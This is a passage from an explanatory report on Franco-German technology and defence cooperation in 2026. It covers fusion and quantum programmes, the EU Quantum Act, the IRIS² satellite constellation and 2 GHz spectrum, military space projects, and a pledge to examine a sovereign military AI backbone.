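Spending on the military plans may be even harder for outsiders to follow, because the German government sent the defence ministry's data on cooperation with France to parliament in separate annexes, which it classified for official use only. If the backbone gets a budget, the public may not see all of it.

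### How the leaders and the press presented the day

Before the meeting, Macron said he wanted to discuss Ukraine, European security and defence with Merz. He added that the two countries planned closer cooperation in space, quantum technology, AI and energy, according to The Quantum Insider's *French National Quantum Update* (2026).

At the press conference in Brühl, Merz grouped the results under three questions: how to protect the two countries, strengthen their economies and move Europe forward. Technology came under the economy. The German government's summary, *Working together to build a secure Europe* (Bundesregierung, 2026), mentions targeted support for AI, microelectronics and fusion, as well as coordination on satellite frequencies and IRIS². It leaves out quantum technology and wrongly spells out IRIS² as the name of an infrared imaging system.

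In a Reuters report published by the Miami Herald as *France, Germany expand defence partnership as Europe seeks more military autonomy* (2026), the leaders talked more about security and trade. They accused China of subsidising its industry at at least eight times the level in other economies. Merz thought the nuclear cooperation might eventually lead to a new doctrine, though it was too early to say. Macron promised France would always pay for its own nuclear weapons.

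Macron did speak about one technology project, FCAS. He said the manufacturers were making progress on its remaining parts, including the combat cloud, and promised tighter governance and supervision of future defence projects. With the French election due in spring 2027, reporters also asked Merz whether he would be comfortable working with the far-right leader Marine Le Pen. He answered that Germany's hand would remain extended to France whoever the voters chose.

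Most news coverage led with defence. Euronews' *Macron and Merz agree to deepen defence ties* (2026) put defence and China in its headline. *Le Monde*'s headline, as listed in Ifri's *French-German Council of Ministers, 16-17. July 2026* (2026), said that the two countries wanted to showcase military cooperation after the collapse of FCAS. The German news agency dpa led that day with *Germany and France launch nuclear cooperation* (2026). Five days later, *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, focused on exercises and long-range weapons.

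A second dpa story, *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026), was the exception. It appeared on 18 July and opened with AI, space, fusion and quantum technology. To illustrate the fusion agreement, dpa quoted the governments' recognition of fusion's "crucial role" in future energy supply, a statement that does not commit either government to any action.

The emphasis on defence was reasonable. The refuelling exercise had already taken place, and German troops were to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time later in the year. Much of the technology section continued work from Toulon, and its new parts had no funding yet. Merz kept the same emphasis in a later speech, which the German government published, describing the outcome at Nörvenich as cooperation in defence and security policy that extended to a nuclear partnership.

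The military AI plan did get attention of its own, some of it exaggerated. Neither government said on 17 July that it would build a rival to Palantir's military AI software. The Next Web's headline said France and Germany had pledged to build one, although its article correctly reported a commitment to "examine" one. Politico reported that the two countries had promised only to consider developing an alternative, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026). The German defence ministry's press release also used the word *prüfen* ("examine").

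## Fusion and quantum research

In July 2026, the French and German governments put short passages on fusion and quantum technology in the Brühl conclusion and signed a separate paper on each. The fusion paper concerns collaboration between French and German researchers. The governments intended the quantum paper to influence a European law, which the European Commission proposed four months later.

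### How fusion works

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most projects use two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. When their nuclei merge, they form a helium nucleus and a free neutron, which together weigh just under 0.4 percent less than the original pair. The missing mass becomes energy, and the neutron carries about four fifths of that energy. In a power station, the neutrons would heat a thick wall around the reaction, and the heat would drive a turbine.

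The nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. To make enough of them collide, engineers must heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees, at which point it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. No solid container can hold the plasma, so most designs use magnetic fields to keep it away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. The field lines have to twist as they go round the ring, or the particles drift outwards and escape.

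A tokamak produces this twist with a strong electric current inside the plasma. Its magnets can be fairly simple, but the current is hard to sustain for long and sometimes collapses, which can damage the machine. A stellarator produces the twist with magnets bent into complicated shapes, so it does not need the current. It can in principle run without interruption, but it is much harder to design and build.

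Laser fusion uses powerful lasers rather than magnets. The lasers compress a fuel pellet a few millimetres wide so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy came to about 1 percent of the electricity used. Later shots produced more fusion energy, but a power station would need far more efficient lasers and about ten shots a second.

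### What each country brings

France hosts ITER, the world's largest fusion experiment, which is under construction at Cadarache in Provence. The EU pays a little under half of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States share the rest. ITER is a tokamak designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity. Nearby, the French atomic energy commission, CEA, runs a smaller tokamak called WEST, which held a plasma for just over 22 minutes in February 2025. CEA also operates the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, mainly for nuclear weapons research. SupraFusion, a national programme on superconducting magnets for fusion, has about €50 million in funding.

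Germany has the largest stellarator, Wendelstein 7-X in Greifswald, and a tokamak, ASDEX Upgrade, in Garching near Munich. Bavaria wants a successor to ASDEX Upgrade and a new stellarator in Garching, where university physicists work on laser fusion with start-ups, according to NEI Magazine.

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's (KIT) tritium laboratory are working towards a closed fuel cycle, which every fusion plant using tritium will need. Tritium is radioactive, half of it decays in about twelve years, and hardly any exists in nature. A power station would therefore have to make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium, then extract the tritium and feed it back in. KIT described this work when its home state, Baden-Württemberg, joined an alliance of German states for fusion research. Six other states had founded the alliance in October 2025, according to World Nuclear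 News' *Six German states unite for fusion research*.

The German federal government has committed much more money to fusion since 2025. On 1 October 2025 the cabinet adopted an action plan with more than €2 billion for research, infrastructure and demonstration projects by 2029, World Energy reported. In May 2026 the figure was around €2.4 billion for the current legislative period, according to *Germany promotes fusion technology* (2026) on deutschland.de. The two sums cover nearly the same years and probably include much of the same money, so they should not be added together.

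Less than two weeks after the Brühl meeting, research minister Dorothee Bär announced three fusion hubs, with main sites in Karlsruhe, Garching and Biblis in southern Hesse. *Federal Government establishes fusion hubs* (2026) says the hubs are meant to bring Germany closer to the world's first commercial fusion power station. The locations build on existing work. At Biblis, for example, the start-up Focused Energy wants to build a laser fusion plant on the site of a closed nuclear power station.

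French and German strengths in fusion fit together quite well. France hosts ITER and has long experience of running tokamaks and licensing nuclear sites, while Germany has the leading stellarator, the tritium laboratory and most of the new public money. But Germany wants to build the world's first commercial fusion plant at home, and French companies have their own plans. Cooperation is easiest on what every design needs, such as tritium, heat-resistant materials and superconductors. It will be harder once companies from both countries compete for the same investors.

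### The declaration of intent and the nuclear IPCEI

According to the German research ministry's announcement, reprinted by Silicon Saxony, the two research ministers recognised fusion in their declaration as a safe, sustainable and carbon-neutral contribution to future energy supply and reaffirmed their intention to cooperate more closely. The Franco-German Ministerial Council added that the two countries "are establishing a framework for enhanced cooperation". Neither the announcement nor the Council's conclusion specifies a joint machine, budget, governing body or date for this framework. Fusion is also among the priorities for new measures in the Joint Research Action Plan, signed the same day.

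Fusion can fairly be called "safe" in the sense that a plant cannot run out of control, because the reaction stops as soon as the plasma cools. Its neutrons would still make the surrounding structure radioactive, leaving waste that should decay much faster than the spent fuel of today's reactors.

The planned Important Project of Common European Interest on innovative nuclear technologies is a more likely source of money for companies. The German economy and research ministries announced on 18 May 2026 that Germany would take part. They aim to bring research institutes, start-ups and established industry together and move fusion from the laboratory into industrial use, and the project is due to start in 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Federal government promotes European fusion technology* (2026).

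Germany limited its part to fusion, Clean Energy Wire reported, and excluded fission, the process used in existing nuclear power stations. Germany closed its last three in 2023, while France gets about two thirds of its electricity from fission. In Brühl, the cabinets used the phrase "nuclear technologies/fusion", which suited both positions. A shared project with separate national budgets allows France to support new fission reactors without German money going to them. This may be why fusion has become a convenient subject for two governments that have long argued about nuclear power.

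Germany has since taken the first formal step. On 24 August, its research ministry published a funding guideline that prepares a national call for expressions of interest from companies across the whole fusion supply chain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Germany is preparing funding for fusion projects under the European IPCEI* (2026). Earlier projects of this kind often took years to get from an expression of interest to a grant approved by the European Commission, so a start in 2027 looks ambitious.

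### Whether fusion can come in time

Fusion may arrive too late to do much about climate change. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, the machine begins research operation in 2034 and switches to deuterium and tritium in 2039. A demonstration plant that supplies the grid would come later if it depended on ITER's results. Germany's climate law requires the country to be climate neutral by 2045, six years after that switch, which is very little time to design, license and build even one plant of a new kind.

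Start-ups in both countries don't intend to wait, and hope that better superconductors and lasers will allow smaller machines, which are quicker to build and improve. They could be right, since much of ITER's delay came from its size and from dividing the work among so many governments. But even if one of them connected a plant to the grid in the late 2030s, Europe would need dozens more plants before fusion replaced much coal or gas.

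Fusion is too far off to help with Germany's immediate energy problems. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that some coal plants might have to stay open longer while the country builds gas-fired ones, according to Clean Energy Wire.

The governments mostly reply that they are planning for a longer period. In Brühl they spoke of the "future energy needs of Europe and the world" and did not tie fusion to any climate target. The German states in the research alliance argued that pursuing magnetic and laser fusion in parallel "distributes technological risks". The nuclear project is supposed to bring fusion power sooner by preparing suppliers before anyone has a working plant.

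This is a good argument for research, because people will still need electricity after 2045, but a poor one for including fusion in plans to meet the 2045 target. Germany can afford to fund both fusion research and renewable power. The €2.4 billion for fusion over a four-year term is about €600 million a year, while the federal government spent more than €15 billion to support renewable electricity in 2025. The objection would be much stronger if ministers began to cite fusion as a reason to build less wind and solar power.

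### What quantum technologies do

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single atoms, electrons or particles of light. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both, and links them so that they behave as one system. A quantum program is designed so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. This works only for certain problems, such as simulating molecules or finding the prime factors of very large numbers.

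Governments connect quantum computers with security mainly because of factoring. Factoring 15 into 3 times 5 is easy, but no ordinary computer can factor a well-chosen number of several hundred digits in a useful time, and much of today's encryption depends on this. A large, reliable quantum computer could do it. An intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has such a computer. A diplomatic cable that has to stay secret for 25 years is therefore already at risk if the computer is 15 years away.

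There are two main ways to protect encrypted data against quantum computers. Post-quantum cryptography uses new mathematical methods that run on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks from quantum ones. Quantum key distribution sends an encryption key as single particles of light, and anyone who intercepts them disturbs them and so can be detected. It needs special equipment, and over long distances in optical fibre it depends on relay stations that users have to trust. In January 2024 the French and German cybersecurity agencies, with their Dutch and Swedish counterparts, advised that quantum key distribution was suitable only for niche uses and that post-quantum cryptography should take priority. Under a roadmap that EU governments agreed in 2025, states should start switching to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026 and finish for the most sensitive uses by the end of 2030.

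Quantum sensors measure gravity, magnetic fields, rotation or time very precisely. A submarine or aircraft could use them to navigate without satellites, for instance when an enemy is jamming the signal. They can also help geologists look for minerals or doctors examine the brain. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a research briefing, concluded that because quantum technologies have civil and military uses, they can both strengthen and threaten the EU's sovereignty.

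Quantum technology is less mature than the political language suggests. Quantum computers and quantum communication still have mostly hypothetical uses, and sensors are finding their first applications but are usually not fully developed, according to the introduction to a set of expert statements by Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *Tech-Souveränität*. In a study for the French think tank Ifri, Pajot (2026) argued that it would be "a serious mistake" for governments to wait until basic research produces usable products, because control of the technology will affect how independently states can act. This argument is clearly right for encryption, which takes many years to replace, but less certain for quantum computers.

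### National quantum programmes

France launched a national quantum strategy worth roughly €1.8 billion in 2021, according to The Quantum Insider's *High-Level French and German Officials Meet to Strengthen Quantum Ties* (2026). The state was to provide a little over half, and EU programmes and companies the rest. In 2024 the defence ministry's procurement agency added PROQCIMA, a competition worth up to €500 million. Five French start-ups began work on different designs, and the agency planned to drop the weaker ones in stages until two remained. The agency wants prototypes with 128 logical qubits by 2030. A logical qubit is a group of ordinary qubits that correct one another's errors. Today's machines need this error correction before they can run long calculations.

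Germany's federal government adopted a quantum action plan in 2023 with about €3 billion in funding up to 2026. Quantum technology and fusion are two of the six key technologies in its High-Tech Agenda, and the government has published a roadmap for each of them, according to Bionity's *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies*. The agenda calls for at least two error-corrected quantum computers at a leading European level by 2030.

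These funding plans cover periods that have ended or are about to end, so they are a poor guide to what either country will spend from 2027. They do show that the two programmes overlap, since each country is paying for at least two advanced machines by the same year. Some duplication is sensible while nobody knows which type of qubit will work best, but it becomes wasteful if each country protects its own companies after the evidence favours another country's.

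Some cooperation predates the July paper. Under a European project, the French company Pasqal built two similar quantum machines with more than 100 qubits each, one for a CEA computing centre near Paris and one for the Jülich research centre in Germany. On 12 May 2026, a group of companies and research organisations signed a declaration of intent to cooperate more closely on quantum technologies. CEA's *French and German partners strengthen cooperation on quantum technologies* (2026) links the declaration to the agenda agreed in Toulon. The Quantum Insider noted that the declaration created neither a joint venture nor a way of funding one.

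### The position paper and the EU Quantum Act

France and Germany used their joint position paper of 17 July to seek from the EU what these national programmes lack. They asked the Commission for a coordinated industrial strategy and warned that Europe could lose its competitive edge without stronger governance, dedicated funding and more attention to technological sovereignty, as Tar and Newman reported. The Commission had originally planned to present the Quantum Act in the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's legislative tracking page, *Quantum Act*. Because of the delay, the two governments could still comment before the Commission settled its text.

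The Commission presented the proposal on 25 November. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists the proposal's three pillars as research excellence, bringing quantum technology into use, and secure systems and supplies. The table compares the proposal with the main publicly known requests from France and Germany.

| Subject in the joint paper | What the Commission proposed |
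|---|---|
| Coordinated strategy and stronger governance | A Quantum Europe Framework Initiative to bring EU and national programmes under shared priorities |
| Public procurement | Public bodies may buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies or approved partners |
| Dedicated funding | No fixed budget, but preparations for an investment fund shared with other technologies |
| International cooperation | Access for partners from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU |

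The proposal covers all four subjects, though this does not prove that the paper changed it. The European Parliament's briefing written a few days before the proposal shows that the Commission was already considering a single research framework and special rules on who could win public contracts.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already manages the EU's shared supercomputers, would run the new initiative. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* that it would hold contests on difficult engineering problems and build shared testing facilities. Each member state would have at least one centre to help companies, and projects close to the market could receive a "strategic" label that gives them easier access to EU funding.

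The procurement rule would have the most immediate effect. A company would count as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it, and the rule would also cover subcontractors. IBM runs a quantum data centre in Ehningen, near Stuttgart, but under Stanciuc's reading, a German university could not buy a machine from IBM's German subsidiary unless the United States became an approved partner. Kettemann and colleagues describe a slightly softer rule for strategic infrastructure and industrial projects, which other companies could join if they met strict conditions.

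This test is much stricter than the one in the two countries' digital sovereignty paper of June 2026, which let a supplier's strengths offset its weaknesses. A strict rule makes some sense for quantum technology because Europe still has competitive suppliers. About a third of the world's quantum companies are European, according to Stanciuc. In cloud computing, a similar rule would exclude most of the market.

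The rule could also hurt the companies it is meant to help. American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion from private investors in 2025, while those in the EU raised €1.1 billion. A French or German start-up that needs a large sum to build its next machine may have to raise it in the United States. If the American investor gains control, the start-up loses its public customers in Europe. The rule therefore works only if European investors offer enough money, so the proposal's main weakness is its lack of a budget.

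The Commission left quantum funding to the EU's next long-term budget and the rules of the relevant programmes, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). The planned Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would buy shares in companies. The €50 billion often mentioned with it is only the size the Commission hopes the fund will reach, and other industries would share it, according to GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026). European governments have announced €8.6 billion for quantum technology, more than the €5.3 billion announced in the United States, so public money is not Europe's worst problem.

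France and Germany are partly responsible for this gap. They asked for dedicated quantum funding in one paper, but said in the Brühl conclusion the same day that the next EU budget must "stabilize national contributions". The EU can do both only if it finds new income or spends less on something else, such as farming or poorer regions.

In early reactions to the proposal, researchers and companies at a quantum conference in Dublin supported it but pointed to gaps in the supply of materials and components, according to *Quantum leaders back EU's Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026). Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, welcomed its treatment of post-quantum cryptography but thought the Commission had missed a chance to set ethical principles while most applications are still being developed. The draft has few provisions on standards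 or prohibited uses. That is defensible for products that mostly don't exist yet, but sensors with military uses are already close enough to market to need them.

As of early December 2026, the Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both approve it, and either can change the procurement rule or the role of EuroHPC. Even if they agree quickly, money from the next long-term budget will not be available before 2028.

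## Satellites, frequencies and military space

Space has moved faster since July than any other subject in the texts, mainly because the EU had already set up the largest project. Less than two months after the Brühl meeting, manufacturers signed contracts worth more than €5 billion for IRIS², the EU's planned satellite constellation for secure communications. France and Germany also wanted part of a scarce radio band for IRIS². They have not settled how IRIS² should fit with the separate constellation that Germany is planning for its armed forces.

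### What IRIS² is for and what it costs

IRIS² stands for Infrastructure for Resilience, Interconnectivity and Security by Satellite. The EU wants it to give governments, armed forces and emergency services a connection that works when ground networks fail and that no foreign company can switch off. The operators will also sell capacity to businesses and households. Since 2022, Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. European governments saw how useful the network was and how much power it gave SpaceX's owner.

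A terminal on a vehicle, ship or roof sends data to a satellite overhead, which relays it to a ground station, if necessary through other satellites. A low satellite covers only a small part of the Earth and moves out of view within minutes, so continuous coverage requires hundreds of them. A few satellites in higher orbits can cover most of the globe, but with a longer delay. A signal takes about 8 milliseconds to travel to a satellite at 1,200 kilometres and back, 53 at 8,000 kilometres, and 240 at 36,000 kilometres, the altitude of traditional communications satellites.

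The European Space Agency (ESA) oversees the technical work. According to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026), the constellation will have 330 satellites in low orbit and 18 in medium orbit. The European Commission and the operators set these numbers in an agreement signed on 7 August 2026, which added 66 low-orbit satellites for defence, security and emergency services. This raises secure government capacity by 60 percent within the EU and 54 percent worldwide. The first launches are expected by 2029, with services starting gradually from that year.

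The satellite operators SES of Luxembourg, Eutelsat of France and Hispasat of Spain run the project as a consortium called SpaceRISE. In December 2024 they signed a 12-year concession with the Commission to design, build and operate the system, partly with their own money. The manufacturers include Airbus, Thales Alenia Space, OHB of Germany and Aerospacelab of Belgium.

The expected cost was €10.6 billion when the concession began. It is now €15.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites*. ESA attributed the increase to faster deployment and added defence capacity. The money is to come from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states are still negotiating, and from individual countries. Poland has committed €656 million and Hungary €500 million, and Spain has announced between €1.6 billion and €2 billion. ESA did not name France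 or Germany among these additional contributors, though both pay through the EU budget.

### The four principles

In Brühl, the two cabinets agreed on four principles for IRIS², each of which answers a familiar worry about the programme.

They asked first for timely services. When the EU founded the programme in 2023, it planned full operation by 2027, but the first launches are now likely around 2029. Governments that cannot wait will look elsewhere. Italy was discussing a contract of about €1.5 billion with SpaceX in early 2025, and the Toulon agenda already included a search for interim capacity.

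The cabinets also wanted the programme to distinguish between user groups by their needs for bandwidth, delay, security and quality of service. A special forces unit may send very little data but needs a link that resists jamming. A field hospital sending scans needs bandwidth, and a drone pilot needs little delay. A single service for everyone would be too weak for the soldiers or too expensive for a farm that only wants broadband.

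The third principle is a commercial approach that attracts private investment and competition. Low-orbit satellites wear out within roughly a decade, and without enough paying customers, governments would have to pay most of the cost of replacing them each time.

The fourth is public-private partnership, which brings companies' money and engineering into a public project. The Franco-German Ministerial Council added that markets should stay open to other commercial players. Otherwise, a consortium with billions in public support could undercut European competitors that have none.

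These principles conflict. The August agreement gave military users more of what they need, but mostly at public expense. Private partners were originally due to provide about €4 billion of the €10.6 billion. If their contribution stays the same, the public share will rise from about three fifths to almost three quarters, making IRIS² less commercial than the two cabinets wanted three weeks earlier.

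France and Germany assigned their high-level working group on space to pursue the principles. The group has no direct say over the programme, because the Commission signs the contracts with SpaceRISE. But the two countries will have a large influence on the next EU budget, and therefore on whether the extra satellites are funded.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the International Space Summit in Paris on 9 and 10 September 2026, where Aerospacelab won a €2.4 billion contract for 264 low-orbit satellites, or about €9 million each, according to Großwald's *IRIS² Low-Orbit Segment Goes to Contract* (2026). Airbus signed for the other 66, which are due in 2029 and will use the military part of the Ka-band, a range of high frequencies. Boero's *Coup de boost pour IRIS², avec un contrat de plusieurs milliards* (2026) reports that in the same month Thales Alenia Space confirmed a contract with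 Eutelsat worth more than €3 billion for all 330 satellites' payloads, the equipment that receives and sends users' signals.

The contracts make IRIS² much harder to abandon. They also give France a strong industrial stake in it, since Eutelsat is a French company whose largest shareholder is the French state, and Thales Alenia Space is Franco-Italian.

For the summit, France and Germany had promised to support the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Operators register their plans with the ITU through a government, and later applicants normally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones. IRIS² depends on this system because two satellites transmitting on the same frequency over the same area can drown out each other's signals. If a large space power ignored the rules, the EU could do little to protect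 its signals.

### How a satellite reaches an ordinary phone

The most valuable frequencies under discussion are in the 2 GHz band for mobile satellite services. Phones would send to satellites between 1980 and 2010 megahertz (MHz) and receive between 2170 and 2200 MHz. These ranges are next to frequencies that mobile networks already use, so manufacturers can add them to normal phones without a large external antenna. The industry calls this connection between a phone and a satellite direct-to-device.

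Distance is the main difficulty. A satellite 600 kilometres up is 300 times as far from a phone as a mast 2 kilometres away, and because a signal weakens with the square of the distance, the satellite's signal arrives 90,000 times weaker. The satellite makes up for this with a very large antenna. It also moves at more than 7 kilometres a second, which shifts the signal's frequency, much as a siren changes pitch as it passes. The phone has to correct for that shift, and newer mobile phone standards specify how. Many older phones will not work in the band.

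The service will not replace mobile networks, because everyone within a satellite beam shares its capacity, and one beam can cover an area more than a hundred kilometres wide. With 5 MHz of spectrum, a beam might carry about 5 megabits per second, enough for a few hundred phone calls or one person watching a film in high definition. The service would be most useful in mountains, at sea, or after a flood has destroyed the masts.

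SpaceX and others can also offer direct-to-device service on frequencies borrowed from a mobile operator. This is awkward in Europe because satellite beams can cross borders, and a different company may hold the same frequency in the neighbouring country. The 2 GHz band avoids this problem because the EU has set it aside for satellites in all 27 member countries.

### Who will get the 2 GHz band

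Two American companies, Viasat and EchoStar, hold the band today. The Commission granted the rights in 2009 to Inmarsat Ventures and Solaris Mobile, which these companies now own. The rights expire in May 2027, according to *Who Can Win Europe's 2 GHz Satellite Spectrum After May 2027?* by Canales (2026), who used to work at Viasat. The new rights are to last 20 years and can be renewed once, so a European operator that misses this round might have to wait until the late 2040s.

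A government could own hundreds of satellites and still be unable to reach a firefighter's phone if it had no right to use suitable frequencies. France and Germany therefore asked in Brühl that the EU regulation reserve for IRIS² an "adequate portion" of the band for direct-to-device services. They set out their position in joint non-papers, including a "Frequencies Memo" and a "Joint Analysis MSS 2 GHz".

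They also wanted the satellite operators to sell wholesale capacity to mobile companies on fair and transparent terms. Otherwise an operator could sign an exclusive deal with one mobile company in each country, and customers of the others would have no signal in the mountains.

The request came after the European Commission had proposed something similar. The table shows how the Commission wanted to divide the band, according to its *Commission proposes new authorisation for mobile satellite services* (2026), published on 27 May. The band has six blocks, each with 5 MHz for sending and 5 MHz for receiving.

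| Blocks | Use | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Governments, security and armed forces | An EU operator, which must integrate its service with IRIS² |
| 2 | Commercial | EU operators new to the market |
| 2 | Commercial | EU and non-EU operators |

The reserved government blocks would connect soldiers and rescue workers. Ordinary customers would get service through the four commercial blocks, so giving IRIS² its share does not by itself provide them with a signal. The first IRIS² satellites cannot serve them either, because ordinary phones cannot receive the military Ka-band. Satellites that work at 2 GHz still need funding.

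On 1 December, EU ministers agreed their position. Maci (2026) reported in *Frequenze satellitari, scatto Ue sulla sovranità* that they kept two thirds of the band for European operators and tightened the conditions on security and control. In a statement ELTA published as *Europos ministrų ambicija*, the Lithuanian transport ministry said one third would go to IRIS². France and Germany have thus got most of what they asked for on IRIS² so far.

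The European Parliament's industry committee had voted for a similar three-part division on 19 November. Its chief negotiator, the Austrian conservative Angelika Winzig, said that quality should count for more than price in the selection: "Europe's future in space must not go to the highest bidder" (APA-OTS's *Winzig* (2026), translated from German). Parliament and the member states must now agree on one text. Lithuania, which will chair the ministers' meetings from January 2027, wants to finish quickly.

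Telecompaper's *EU members confirm plan to reserve 2 GHz spectrum for local players* expects the EU to be able to award the rights in early 2027. A legal note from June, Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes new authorization regime for mobile satellite services*, inferred from the Commission's budget planning that the law might not pass until late 2027 or 2028. The institutions have since moved faster than that, but choosing among competing companies also takes time, so a gap after May 2027 is quite possible. The member states' draft from mid-November would let Viasat and EchoStar ask for three more years, and Parliament's text would let them ask for two. Under the member states' draft, they could continue only the kinds of service they had supplied for at least five years, and could not sell or lease the rights.

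The United States objects to the plan, and in October its ambassador threatened the EU with retaliation, according to SatNews' *U.S. Ambassador Warns EU of Retaliation Over Satellite Spectrum Reservations* (2026). American companies have a reasonable complaint, because they would have to compete for a small part of a band that two of them now hold entirely. They also have more experience with direct-to-device services, so European customers might get better service sooner if the EU chose the strongest applicants.

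The security argument is convincing for the two government blocks, because an army can't depend on a link that a foreign government could order a company to cut. The argument is weaker for the commercial blocks reserved for newcomers, because reserved frequencies provide no service until someone launches satellites to use them. Both holders of the 2009 rights did not launch their main satellites for the band until 2017.

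Four of Europe's largest mobile companies confirmed in October that they were working on a joint plan for satellite spectrum (Jewett, 2026, *European MNOs Team Up for MSS D2D Spectrum in Europe*). The four, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone, had not yet chosen a satellite supplier, according to EconoTimes' *EU Proposal Would Levy Satellite Spectrum Fees as Four Telecoms Weigh Bid* (2026). If they chose an American supplier, Europe would own the frequencies but still depend on American satellites. Vodafone has its headquarters in Britain, outside the EU, which could complicate a bid for the reserved blocks.

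### A European constellation and a German one

At Nörvenich, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council promised to explore how IRIS², "promoted by France", could work with "Germany's future national constellation". This wording makes IRIS² sound like a French preference, although both cabinets, in Brühl on the same day, called it the data backbone of a future European space system.

Germany can afford its own satellite network. In September 2025 its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced €35 billion in military space spending by 2030. Part of that is for low-orbit communications satellites, at least 100 of them according to press reports in early 2026.

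France's main argument for a shared system is scale. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth and spends only a few minutes of each orbit near Germany. The same satellites could serve Poland or Spain at little extra cost, so it seems wasteful for each country to launch its own. Europe already competes with an American company that has thousands of satellites in orbit, and splitting European orders would keep prices high. France also gave up a third satellite in its Syracuse IV military communications series and intends to use IRIS², the European constellation, instead, so it has more to lose than most countries if Germany's money and attention go elsewhere.

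Germany wants its own network partly because its armed forces want to decide for themselves who gets capacity in a war, without first sharing it out among 27 governments. Timing also matters, because their planners assume that Russia could be able to attack NATO territory by 2029, and IRIS² only begins to launch that year. A second network would also give an enemy more to destroy. Germany has an industrial grievance as well, since it pays roughly a quarter of the national contributions to the EU budget but SpaceRISE has no German member. In 2024 Robert Habeck, then economy minister, complained to the Commission that IRIS² was too expensive and shared out the work unfairly.

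Germany's argument about control is stronger than its argument about delay, because a new national constellation could easily run late too and would compete with IRIS² for the same factories and rockets. The French argument is most persuasive for routine traffic and less so for the few links that an army must have at any moment. France itself keeps its existing Syracuse satellites under national command.

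The compromise at Nörvenich was "federated" systems, in which each owner keeps control of its satellites but users can switch between networks. If an enemy jammed the German network, a German frigate could switch to IRIS² without changing its equipment. For this to work, engineers would have to agree on compatible terminals, encryption and rules about who has priority. The Commission and SpaceRISE would also have to take part, because France cannot change an EU system by itself. ESA still listed the detailed design of IRIS² among the next steps in August, so there is some time to build in a connection. Adding one will become more expensive once Airbus and Aerospacelab start production.

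### Reconnaissance, early warning and rockets

Cooperation on reconnaissance satellites is older. The two countries have given each other access to their satellite images since an agreement in 2002. France has concentrated on optical satellites, which take very detailed pictures but cannot see through clouds. Germany has concentrated on radar satellites, which work through clouds and at night. At Nörvenich the two countries promised to intensify their work on the next generation. The exchange remains attractive as long as neither country builds both kinds for itself, but Germany's growing space budget makes building both more tempting.

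JEWEL, short for Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout, is a newer project that France and Germany launched in October 2025 to detect missile attacks. It has three parts, which correspond to the stages of a missile's flight and the response to it:

1. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the engine soon after launch and estimate where the missile came from.
2. Once the engine burns out, radars on land or at sea pick up the missile and measure its path.
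3. A command system combines the data, predicts where the missile will land and passes the warning to air defences and civil authorities.

A ballistic missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres takes about 15 minutes to reach its target, so detecting it even a minute earlier matters. European countries now rely mostly on American satellites for the first warning. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and European governments had to consider that it might do the same to them. At Nörvenich, France and Germany agreed to continue all three parts of JEWEL and to admit further partners in a "deliberate approach". More partners would share the cost and offer better radar sites, but each would also want a say in how the system works.

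The two governments also promised to make more use of Ariane 6 and other European rockets for military satellites. This requires a bigger change from Germany than from France. France launched its latest optical reconnaissance satellite on Ariane 6 in March 2025, while Germany launched its current radar satellites on SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2022 and 2023. The phrase "other European launchers" could include the smaller rockets that German start-ups such as Isar Aerospace are developing.

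Launch capacity may be a bigger obstacle than political will. Ariane 6 makes only a few flights a year, and Amazon has booked 18 flights for its internet constellation. If each rocket carried 30 satellites, the low-orbit part of IRIS² alone would need 11 launches, and the German constellation several more. In August, ESA said that launches for IRIS² had yet to be bought.

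## The defence AI pledge and the dispute over Arcadia

At Nörvenich, France and Germany set out their plan for military AI in one sentence, saying they "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone" to "foster data sovereignty". The Franco-German Defence and Security Council wanted them to consider data-centric security, AI and cloud products from both countries, citing the French system Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions".

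Officials could keep the pledge by recommending that each army choose its own system and that engineers agree on a common data format. The pledge did not commit France and Germany to building a rival to Palantir, although some headlines said it did.

The word "backbone" also leaves open what the two countries would share. It could mean only the lower layers, such as networks, cloud servers and data-access rules, or it could mean one system for both armies, as much of the press understood it. Arcadia is mainly a command system for officers that runs on top of the lower layers. Two armies can share those layers and still have different command systems, much as people with different e-mail programs can write to each other. Germany has far less reason to object to sharing the lower layers than to adopting a single system.

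### From sensor data to a commander's picture

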